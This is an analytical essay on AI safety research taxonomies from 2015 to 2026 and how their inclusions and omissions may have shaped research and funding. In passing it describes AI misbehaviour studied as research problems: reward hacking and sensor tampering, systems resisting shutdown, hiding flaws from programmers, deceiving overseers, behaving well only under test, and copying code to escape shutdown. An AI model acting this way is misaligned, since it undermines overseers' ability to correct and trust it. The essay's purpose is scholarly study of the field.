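# What Machine Learning Safety Taxonomies Left Out, 2016 to 2026, and Whether It Mattered

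## What research taxonomies are and how their effects can be tested

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning safety is research on how to keep such systems from doing harm. The field is young and its borders are unsettled. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have repeatedly published research taxonomies, which are lists that divide the field into named problems. A taxonomy is usually intended as an agenda for other researchers, and it describes some earlier work on each problem and suggests experiments.

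One reason to list research problems is to recruit researchers, because a named problem with a suggested experiment gives a doctoral student somewhere to start. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky was planning to make AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he observed that few people at the organisations devoted to the subject had much experience of mainstream machine learning. He thought a community of researchers would be hard to build "in the absence of concrete technical challenges".

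Funders also use these lists. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems. Within days, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper, in a post with the same title, as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Ten years later, steering research money is still one of the stated aims of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

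Respectability was another concern. Public discussion of AI accidents in the mid-2010s focused on superintelligent machines, and Amodei and colleagues thought this focus invited needless speculation. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. Karnofsky feared that if funders pushed lines of research that leading researchers did not support, people might take the whole subject less seriously. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was a successor to the 2016 list. In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, Hendrycks described its aim as making the case for safety to a broader audience.

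Authors who want to win over working researchers have to favour problems those researchers can start on, and this affects what their lists leave out. Amodei and colleagues, for example, looked for problems "ready for experimentation today". A problem may be missing because nobody yet knew how to run an experiment on it, not because the authors thought it didn't matter.

### Boundaries, gaps and headings

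Every taxonomy has a sorting rule, the question its authors use to decide which category a problem belongs to. A household that sorts its rubbish by material, for example, would end up with different piles if it sorted by whether each item still worked.

A stated exclusion is a problem the authors name but say they will not cover. A silent omission is a problem they neither cover nor mention, so readers cannot tell whether they overlooked it or decided to leave it out. In a merger, the authors put two distinct problems under one heading, so one of them may lose its own name and research programme.

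Stated exclusions are the easiest to study because they leave a dated record. Amodei and colleagues, for instance, ended with a short list of related topics that they called urgent and left to others. Silent omissions are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their list as non-exhaustive, so a gap in it is weak evidence that they thought the missing topic unimportant. The influence of such lists depends on whether readers treated them as complete anyway, which has to be studied separately.

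Researchers disagree about where the field's boundary lies. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. They argue that this view fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Under the simple view, a study of software that rejects loan applicants because of their race is safety research, whereas Amodei and colleagues placed fairness among the related topics outside their subject. Anyone who counts safety papers has to choose a boundary first, and that choice can change the count.

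Most of the early headings concern accidents, meaning unintended harm from a system whose designer meant well. Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Side effects are damage to things the objective left out, such as a vase in a robot's path. Scalable oversight means supervising a system when fully checking its work is too expensive or too hard for people. Safe exploration means letting a system learn by trial and error without trials that do serious or irreversible harm. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, often while assigning high confidence to its output.

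Interpretability, which the 2016 list called transparency, is the study of what happens inside a trained AI system, or model. Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system, as when a criminal trains a program to break into websites. In a security failure, an attacker instead targets someone else's legitimate system, for example by fooling a face-recognition camera.

Two broader terms appeared in the lists later. Systemic safety means reducing dangers that come from the setting in which people use a model, such as insecure software or poor decisions. Societal resilience is a society's ability to absorb and recover from failures and misuse that nobody prevented.

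### The 2015 research priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the list that came before *Concrete Problems*, was much wider. It addressed economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. It first appeared in January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published it that December. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on making AI beneficial. More than 8,000 people signed the institute's open letter supporting the priorities.

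The short-term half opens with economic questions: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, what policies might help people who lose work, and whether GDP will still measure what it should. Law and ethics come next, including autonomous weapons, privacy and liability for self-driving cars. Machine ethics, the question of how a machine should make moral trade-offs, has its own entry, with the example of a car that must weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost.

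Russell and colleagues turn to robustness only after this, and they sort it by how a system can fail. Verification covers whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validity covers whether it was the right system to build. Security covers manipulation by outsiders. Control covers whether people can still correct a running system that turns out to be wrong.

Verifying a system means proving that if its environment satisfies assumptions *φ*, its behaviour satisfies requirements *ψ*. Validity is a separate question, because a verified system can still be harmful if *φ* is false in the real world or *ψ* was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues borrow the example of a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can endlessly empty its container on to the floor and clean up the same dirt again. In later vocabulary, a false *φ* is close to distributional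 shift, and the vacuum cleaner's *ψ* can lead to reward hacking.

The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems far more capable than those of 2015. Validity includes agents that manipulate their own reward signals. Security includes "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, and control includes systems that resist being switched off because being off would stop them from finishing their task. Interpretability has no heading in either half. Misuse is split between the entries on weapons and cyber-attacks and is not named as a category.

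This breadth makes the document a useful baseline. Amodei and colleagues noted that it discussed accidents more briefly, alongside several other topics, and they limited their own paper to accidents. Economics, law and machine ethics were therefore missing from the second prominent list. If such lists influence what researchers work on, those subjects should have received a smaller share of attention within safety research after 2016, though each has its own research community and could have grown there instead.

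Other agendas followed. Jessica Taylor and colleagues wrote one in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies very advanced AI. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduces that agenda through six potential problems with highly capable systems. Jan Leike and colleagues built theirs in 2018 around reward modelling, in which a system learns its objective from human feedback. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) addressed systems that serve several parties at once. In 2025 an international meeting in Singapore produced the first edition of the consensus that Casper and Mindermann helped revise a year later.

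| Date | Taxonomy | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence | Russell and colleagues |
| June 2016 | Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Amodei and colleagues |
| 2016 | Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems | Taylor and colleagues |
| 2018 | Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling | Leike and colleagues |
| June 2020 | AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES) | Critch and Krueger |
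| 2021 | Unsolved Problems in ML Safety | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| 2025 | Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities | Participants in the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety |
| July 2026 | The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities | Casper and Mindermann, with more than 100 contributors |

### Testing for influence

Some writers take the influence of these lists for granted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with defining the agenda from which work on alignment, control and interpretability emerged. But interpretability research, at least, had already begun when *Concrete Problems* appeared. In that paper, Amodei and colleagues left transparency to others and cited existing work on it, including a 2015 essay by Olah, one of the co-authors.

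The claim that a taxonomy steered the field can be tested. If it did, students picked thesis topics from its headings, funders copied the headings into calls for proposals, and someone built benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare systems) where none existed. After the taxonomy appears, the problems it lists should then gain papers, money and benchmarks faster than those it omits. The omitted problems may end up neglected, meaning that they get too little work relative to their importance, but importance is much harder to measure than papers or dollars. Some records make the comparison easier. For example, Open Philanthropy sorted the recipients of $15.7 million in alignment grants by research direction.

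Growth after a list's publication proves little by itself, because nearly everything in machine learning grew. Suppose that papers on a listed problem increased by 20 per cent a year before the list and 50 per cent a year after it, while growth in papers on an omitted problem went from 20 per cent to 45. The listed problem's growth rate rose by 30 percentage points and the omitted one's by 25, so the list might explain only the 5-point difference. The count of safety papers can also rise without any new research, because a researcher who has studied distributional shift for years may start calling the work "safety" once a well-known list does. The July 2026 consensus is too recent to test by comparing growth before and after it.

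Perhaps the lists only recorded what researchers were already doing. If so, the growth rate of work on the listed problems should not change at publication. Olah wrote when announcing the 2016 paper that the research community had already thought quite a bit about most of its five problems. Amodei and colleagues noted that safe exploration and distributional shift had a sizable body of earlier work, while reward hacking and side effects had less. Growth in work on distributional shift after 2016 could therefore easily be an old trend continuing, so a jump in work on side effects would be better evidence that the lists steered research.

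A different suspicion is that the same people wrote the lists and advised the funders, and this overlap is well documented. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, took part in a 2013 meeting with MIRI as science advisors to Open Philanthropy, according to its record of the meeting. By early 2016 Karnofsky was asking technical advisors which challenges mattered most, with a view to funding work on them. Karnofsky's provisional list, published before *Concrete Problems*, already included agents that seize control of their own rewards, actions with unreasonably far-reaching impacts, and large changes in input data. Karnofsky then disclosed that four of the paper's authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organisation. Dewey, who co-wrote the 2015 list, became the Open Philanthropy officer in charge of AI risk (Dewey, 2017, *Potential Risks from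 Advanced AI*, conference talk).

In a community this small, grants can match the headings of a list even if no one at the funder learned anything from it. Papers are also not the only influence. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes research papers as one of four means by which the community sustains itself, alongside web forums and career advice, forecasting, and prize competitions. Evidence that a list steered research would be stronger if it came from researchers and funders with no ties to the list's authors.

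Transparency research, also called interpretability, helps to separate the list's influence on funding from that of the people who wrote it. Karnofsky's provisional list included transparency, but the five problems in *Concrete Problems* did not. Funders who followed the published headings should therefore have left it out. Yet interpretability was one of four research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, and Bergal and Beckstead, who ran the call, explain that Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, wrote the text for that direction. That looks more like the influence of people than of a list, though much else had changed in the five years since the paper.

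New capabilities may also have driven both the research and the taxonomies. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some of their new problems stemmed from recent progress, such as the unexpected abilities of very large models. Casper and Mindermann likewise attributed their revisions to the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse. On this account, a problem attracts work when a new model makes it pressing, whether or not a taxonomy lists it.

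The most informative cases are those where a taxonomy listed a topic well before models had the relevant capability. Hendrycks and colleagues called for machine learning in cyber-defence in 2021, when they found very little research applying deep learning to cybersecurity. By 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. If defensive research grew in 2022 and 2023, the taxonomy may have contributed, but if it grew only once models could find vulnerabilities themselves, the models are the more likely cause.

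## The taxonomies of 2016 to 2018: accidents in a single system

The 2016 list covers only accidents, meaning unintended harm. Amodei and colleagues trace accidents to a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, and other implementation mistakes. An objective function is the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. In reinforcement learning, where a system (often called an agent) learns by trial and error, researchers call the score a reward.

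### The sorting rule in Concrete Problems

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong. In one category, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so the system would do harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. This category includes side effects and reward hacking. For example, a designer who rewards a robot only for moving a box implicitly assigns no value to anything else in the room.

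Scalable oversight covers the case where the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical, so the system has to extrapolate from a few checks.

The designer may also have the right objective but a bad learning process. The system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but it learned from too little or badly chosen data, or its model is too simple for the task. Amodei and colleagues put safe exploration and distributional shift in this category.

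They illustrate all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office, and they propose experiments for each.

| Problem | What went wrong | The cleaning robot | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Knocks over a vase because that is the faster route | Move a block past fragile obstacles that nobody told the agent to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | Simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own senses |
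| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check | Must treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, with few chances to ask the owner | Learn to balance a pole when the reward is visible in only 10 per cent of attempts |
| Safe exploration | Bad learning process | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | A set of toy worlds with varied but predictable catastrophes |
| Distributional shift | Bad learning process | Uses harsh factory cleaners in an office | A speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech |

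Some of these problems are hard to define. To discourage side effects, a designer could penalise the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the room and its state at the start. But a robot trained this way would resist every change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That removes people's changes from the penalty, but "nothing" is hard to specify, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going.

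Reward hacking is the broadest of the five headings. Amodei and colleagues' examples include a robot that pours bleach down the drain because it earns reward for using cleaning supplies, an advertising system that makes popular adverts more popular still by showing them in larger type, and an agent that tampers with the sensor recording its score. In one example that really happened, an evolutionary algorithm that had to design a circuit to keep time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues argue that these cases have general causes beyond careless design, such as goals the agent can only partly observe, and that researchers can study those causes.

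### What the authors set aside

Near its end, the paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as topics it does not cover. It gives a one-line question for each, such as how to make sure that systems do not discriminate. The authors say that some of this research overlaps with work on accidents.

Russell and colleagues gave control, including machines that resist being switched off, its own heading in 2015. *Concrete Problems* merges the subject into its discussion of side effects, mentioning it only in a parenthesis that describes shutdown as "an interesting problem in its own right". A reader who looked only at the paper's five headings would not know that the problem existed.

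Amodei and colleagues also avoided extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, partly to avoid speculation. They expected the same basic problems to matter more as systems improved, so work on present systems would carry over. Olah described the five problems as minor in 2016 but important for future systems. The authors also considered small accidents in factories or hospitals a concrete threat, and one that could reduce public trust in automated systems. They found the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge".

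### Three cases under the sorting rule

Examples the authors did not choose show the scheme's limits more clearly. If a company trains a chatbot to earn high ratings from its users, and users tend to rate flattering answers highly, the chatbot learns to flatter. The company wants useful answers but rewards pleasing ones, so the objective is wrong and the flattery is a plain case of reward hacking.

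Flattery is also close to the problem of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues contrast how happy a user would be after studying the result for a few hours with a more easily obtained measure, whether the user seems happy at first sight. A company has an oversight problem if it would have liked careful expert reviews of every answer but settled for instant ratings because they cost less. Amodei and colleagues expected oversight problems to overlap with reward hacking, and wrote that easily obtained signals make reward hacking worse. Their list therefore covers flattery well, even though they thought systems that only give recommendations to people had relatively limited potential to cause harm.

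If a criminal uses a model to write software for breaking into company networks and the software works, nothing unexpected has happened from the criminal's point of view, so there is no accident to classify. Amodei and colleagues would call this abuse, which they excluded. In their example, though, the criminal trains the hacking system and so is also its designer. The boundary between abuse and accident is less clear when the criminal uses a model built by a well-meaning company. If the company meant the model to refuse such requests and trained it badly, the failure to refuse looks like an accident. The five problems could cover this failure, but not the criminal's intentions or the defences of the companies under attack.

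The most awkward case is a system that learns the wrong goal from a correct objective. Suppose the cleaning robot earns reward only when rubbish lands in the bin, and a person checks every attempt. In every training office, the bin stands by the window. In a new office where the bin is by the door, the robot carefully carries the rubbish to the window and drops it there.

The objective was right and the checking was thorough, which leaves only a bad learning process. But that category assumes that a system with perfect beliefs would behave correctly, and this robot may know exactly where the bin is and still take rubbish to windows, because that is what it has learned to do. One could answer that a robot with perfect beliefs would also know what its reward had been for. The case would then fit under distributional shift, because the mistake shows up only when the office changes. Which reading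 is right depends on whether a goal counts as a kind of belief, and the 2016 paper does not settle that.

The remedies fit this case less well than the heading does. One technique that Amodei and colleagues review, for prediction tasks, weights each training example *x* by *p\**(*x*)/*p₀*(*x*), where *p₀* is the distribution of situations in training and *p\** is the distribution in use. Situations that are more common in use than in training therefore count for more. If the bin stood away from the window in 1 per cent of training examples but does so in 50 per cent of real offices, each of those rare examples would get a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the robot might learn that the bin is what matters. If the bin stood by the window in every training example, there are no such examples to weight.

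The paper also discusses systems that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask a person for help. This could prevent the robot's mistake if the robot recognises that the bin's new position matters. But every new office differs from the old ones in hundreds of ways, and a robot that asked about all of them would be useless. Learned goals later became a research subject of their own.

### MIRI's agenda for more capable systems

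About a month after *Concrete Problems* was published, MIRI announced a second agenda in *New paper* (2016) and said that about half of its research time would go to it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out the agenda, which has eight topics and two aims. Value specification means making it easier to turn what people want into an objective. Error tolerance means keeping a system safe when the objective is still somewhat wrong. Some topics serve both, and Taylor and colleagues concede that the line between the two aims can blur.

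They also set a much higher standard. They wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than those of 2016, with guarantees such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it worked on the systems of the time but would predictably fail on highly capable ones.

This standard led them to problems that *Concrete Problems* had not listed. One is mild optimisation, the problem of how to build a system that does a job well enough and then stops. Specifying how much is enough does not solve it. If an operator asks for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the first plan the system considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the request.

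Taylor's own proposal was a system, called a quantilizer, that ranks its possible actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. If there are 10,000 equally weighted actions and the top-ranked one is a disaster, an ordinary maximiser always chooses it, while the quantilizer chooses it one time in a hundred. The weights are hard to set, because a random action from the whole range must be safe and one from the top 1 per cent must still achieve the goal.

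Another addition was conservative concepts. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and is told to make more should produce ordinary ones, even if tiny objects that technically count as screwdrivers would be cheaper to make. Taylor and colleagues also wanted systems that could imitate a person doing a complex task, because they thought that doing what a trusted human would have done was a fairly safe goal.

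Averting instrumental incentives is the addition that bears most directly on later worries about deception. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources, avoid being switched off and keep its current objective. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system has an incentive to hide a fault in its objective if it knows its programmers would repair the fault once they noticed it. This heading also covers shutdown, which Amodei and colleagues had mentioned only in parentheses.

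A chart in the MIRI announcement matches the two lists, pairing distributional shift with what Taylor and colleagues call inductive ambiguity identification, and side effects with impact measures. Reward hacking corresponds more roughly to goals defined by the state of the world instead of by sensor readings. Safe exploration has no counterpart, so the MIRI agenda effectively omits it.

The chart also pairs scalable oversight with informed oversight, though they are different problems. Scalable oversight concerns feedback that takes too many resources to provide, while informed oversight concerns a system that may deceive its overseer even when feedback is easy to provide. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that writes novels and lightly disguises a stolen one. A reader smarter than the program could still miss the theft, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.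 They review transparency research as a possible aid to the overseer, and so cover a topic that Amodei and colleagues had excluded, though not under its own heading.

This agenda also helps with the robot that takes rubbish to the window. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army neural network that seemed able to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, and the network had learned to detect brightness. They want a learner that considers both tank type and brightness as possible explanations, and asks a person when the two give different answers for a new picture. A robot built this way would treat "bin" and "window" as rival goals and ask as soon as they called for different actions. However, known methods with firm guarantees worked only for simple sets of explanations, and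 only if one of the explanations was correct.

Agreement between the two lists is weak evidence that the groups found the same problems independently. Taylor and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, and to a lesser extent Amodei and Olah, for seeding many of their initial ideas.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, sorted problems differently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separated specification problems from robustness problems. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues added a third category, assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, used their three categories. It describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance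 as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during use.

Specification and robustness roughly match the 2016 categories of wrong objective and bad learning process. Assurance was the real change because it covers what people can find out and correct, whatever caused the fault. It could therefore include work that the 2016 rule could not place. The workshop's organisers put interpretability, monitoring, interruptibility and privacy under assurance, and fairness under specification, so the scheme now included three of the six topics excluded in 2016. Those placements were the organisers' choices and may not be what Ortega and colleagues had in mind. Misuse and policy still had no entry, and neither did scalable oversight.

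The division spread beyond machine learning researchers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same categories in an introduction to AI safety, with slightly different definitions. It defines assurance as human operators being able to easily analyse and understand a system, which leaves out control. CSET also explicitly excludes some practical matters, including how to train operators and how to fit AI systems into existing networks.

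These changes in wording affect which category a problem falls into. CSET defines specification as making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions. Under that definition, the robot at the window is a specification failure, because its designer wanted the rubbish in the bin. Under the workshop's definition, it is a robustness failure, because the designer had defined the purpose correctly and the robot failed in a new setting. Counting papers by category would give different totals under the two versions of the taxonomy.

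### One learned objective for everything

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, tried to replace a list of problems with a single programme. They asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends. In their approach, a reward model learns from the user's feedback what the user wants, and an agent then learns by reinforcement to get a high score from that model.

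Leike and colleagues deliberately merge several specification problems, among them side effects, resistance to being switched off, cheating when no supervisor is present, and escape from containment, and hope to solve them all by learning the right reward. To show that this is possible in principle, they take *H* to be the set of all histories in which an agent behaves well. If *H* is not empty, a reward given only for histories in *H* makes the best policy a well-behaved one. The proof is sound but shows little, since it assumes that someone can already tell good histories from bad. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a real model might not be able to represent such a reward or learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback.

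The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. For results too complex for a person to judge unaided, Leike and colleagues propose training a sequence of agents, each of which helps the user evaluate the next. A user training an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, could have simpler agents summarise the plot and check the grammar. The researchers describe scalable oversight, one of the five problems of 2016, as a narrower version of the problem they are trying to solve. They leave open whether the simpler agents' mistakes would accumulate.

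The evidence available in 2018 was mixed. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had trained reward models from human preferences on nine Atari games. The learned reward followed the true score closely in some games, such as Beamrider, but not in others, such as Breakout. When they froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent, the agent's score according to the model rose while its true game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues call this kind of reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

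They treat reward hacking more precisely than *Concrete Problems* does, separating reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A more accurate reward model helps against gaming, but a designer may need more secure software and hardware to guard against tampering.

They also name a reward-result gap, the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward it appears to be pursuing. This category partly covers the robot at the window, which behaves as if windows had earned it reward. Most of the causes they list are ordinary training failures, such as too little exploration or badly chosen settings, and they do not develop the idea of an agent that competently pursues a different goal. They bring back interpretability as one of five ways to establish trust in a trained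 agent, alongside design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

The programme covers one agent and one user. Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh the preferences of different users, and when an agent should disobey. The criminal therefore fits less well here than in *Concrete Problems*, because an agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's intentions has, by their definition, solved the alignment problem. The flattering chatbot also fits poorly, because a reward model trained on the reactions of users who enjoy flattery will learn to reward it.

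The four schemes put the same problems in quite different places.

| Problem | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | ICLR | Leike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | A remark under side effects | Averting instrumental incentives | Assurance | Specification |
| Supervision that is too costly or too hard | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight | No entry | The central problem |
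| Dangerous trial and error | Safe exploration | No entry | Robustness | Unacceptable outcomes |
| Interpretability | Excluded | Part of informed oversight | Assurance | A way to establish trust |
| Wrong goal from a correct objective | Closest to distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification | Closest to robustness | Partly the reward-result gap |
| Misuse | Excluded | No entry | No entry | No entry |

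### The case for a narrow list, and its cost

A narrow list gave researchers problems they could work on. Anyone with a standard simulator could hide the reward from the agent in 90 per cent of pole-balancing attempts and see how much worse it learned. Leike and colleagues called their own programme "shovel-ready" for a similar reason. They could take an existing game, hide its score from the agent, and use that score to generate artificial feedback and to check the result.

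The MIRI agenda had no such restriction, and its topics were broader. Taylor and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to measure optimisation, which made it hard to penalise a system for optimising too much. They were also unsure whether "conservative concept" described a real category. These may be the more important questions, but a doctoral student would have had trouble turning either into an experiment. MIRI said that *Concrete Problems* began with the long-term problems most applicable to current systems, because those were the easiest to connect to existing research, while MIRI's older agenda began with the problems that researchers understood least.

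In *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Sodhani (2018) credited papers like *Concrete Problems* with helping the AI community to notice these challenges and "agree on core issues". Sodhani offers no data for this, and the summary's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, had supported Christiano with a grant during the work on *Concrete Problems*. The summary is still reasonable evidence that the five headings had become a standard introduction to the field.

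"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" selected problems that were both important and ready for experiment, which excluded important problems that were hard to test. Toy environments are useful for studying whether a cleaning robot breaks a vase or puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but not for studying a model's effect on millions of people who take its advice, or a criminal's choice of tools. Readiness for experiment is a weaker reason for excluding transparency, because people were already running experiments on it by 2016. The better explanation is that Amodei and colleagues had defined their subject as accidents and saw transparency as a neighbouring field that could progress without their attention.

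That reasoning held better for some of the exclusions than for others. In their short list of related topics, Amodei and colleagues cite six works each on fairness and security, four on transparency, and only one on misuse, an open letter about autonomous weapons. The list was not meant as a full survey, so these counts are weak evidence, but they suggest that machine learning researchers were already working on fairness and security in 2016 and that very few were working on misuse.

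## The taxonomies of 2020 to 2022: several agents, monitoring and the systems around a model

The agendas of 2016 to 2018 mostly concern a single AI system working for one person or organisation. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal questioned that focus. They examined 29 directions in technical AI research and asked how each might make human extinction less likely. They chose extinction over catastrophes in general because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone wants to avoid it.

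Earlier writing on the subject often began with superintelligence, meaning a machine much cleverer than the best human minds in almost every field. Critch and Krueger thought a system could threaten human survival without being nearly so clever. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and a machine that consumed physical resources quickly enough could overwhelm people in a similar way. Critch said he wrote ARCHES both to introduce this concept and to show how many kinds of AI research bear on human survival.

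### Counting people and systems

Critch and Krueger sort 29 research directions by the number of people who hand a task to AI and the number of AI systems that carry it out. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough for a system to treat it that way. They then divide the directions by what people need to be able to do: understand the systems (comprehension), tell them what to do (instruction), and stop or repair them when that fails (control). The directions are spread unevenly across these categories.

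| People and AI systems | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One person, several systems | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Several people, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Several people, several systems | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Seventeen of the directions involve more than one person or more than one system, whereas most earlier research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on one of each. Critch and Krueger reviewed five earlier agendas and found that four, including *Concrete Problems*, did not directly address systems that serve several parties. The exception was the 2015 list by Russell and colleagues, whose entries on law and ethics touched on the subject. ARCHES does not rank the directions, so the totals do not measure importance, though Critch scored a range of research areas for neglect later that year.

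The zero in the table marks an area where Critch and Krueger could describe problems but not research that anyone could start. It is unclear, for instance, what shutting down a system means if it can first send a copy of its code to another system. Switching off many systems at once can also be dangerous even when switching off any one of them is safe, just as a hospital can manage for a day without one doctor but not without all of them. A list restricted to problems ready for experiment would have omitted this area, and readers would not have known that anything was missing.

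Critch and Krueger argue that an arrangement of one person and one system would not last long. If someone builds a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers will also have reason to sell copies, and rivals will try to build their own.

Critch and Krueger take seriously the view that governments and companies can handle these complications without new technical research. Countries acted quickly to protect the ozone layer, agreeing to ban the chemicals that destroy it only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The "flash crash" of May 2010 is a counterexample, in which trading programs belonging to competing firms interacted and share prices suddenly collapsed. They do not claim to know which precedent is the better guide, but they argue that it is wise to work out technical solutions before anyone urgently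 needs them.

ARCHES also covers more causes of harm than *Concrete Problems*. Critch and Krueger include people who deploy a dangerous system on purpose, whether from malice, indifference or confusion, and conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as a race between developers. *Concrete Problems* had left out most of these as matters of abuse or policy. But ARCHES explicitly excludes new technologies as hazardous as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons that AI might help people develop. So it covers a terrorist group that builds a dangerous AI system, but not one that uses AI to design a new weapon.

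Each research direction comes with a discussion of how it could backfire. Teaching machines to cooperate, for example, could produce an economy that runs smoothly without people. A system that is unsure whether it is in a test might accept correction more readily, but if it learned to recognise tests, it could behave well only during them.

### Cooperation as a separate field

Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) with researchers mostly at DeepMind. The paper proposed a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It describes alignment as a "vertical" problem, in which a person has authority over a machine and the machine's goals should match the person's. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, where several parties each have a legitimate say and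 their interests partly conflict.

Suppose a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. A car in the next lane will let it in only if it can be sure that the self-driving car will keep crossing and not stay in that lane. Both cars could be perfectly aligned with their own passengers and still get stuck. Dafoe and colleagues think solving such problems takes an understanding of the other parties, communication, commitments that others can believe, and institutions such as norms and laws.

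They also offer rough evidence that machine learning researchers had neglected cooperation. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers about interacting agents by how far the agents' interests conflicted. When machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited this research, around 10 to 15 per cent of the citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other papers on multi-agent systems.

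Pure conflict is rare outside games. When there are three players, two can usually gain by working together, if only against the third. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers favoured two-player games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses because those games are unusually easy to solve. A player can choose the strategy whose worst possible result is best, and a standard method finds that strategy quickly. No such method exists for most games in which the players have some interests in common. Amodei and colleagues also favoured tractable problems, but the preference for these two-player games seems to have shaped research without any taxonomy to encourage it.

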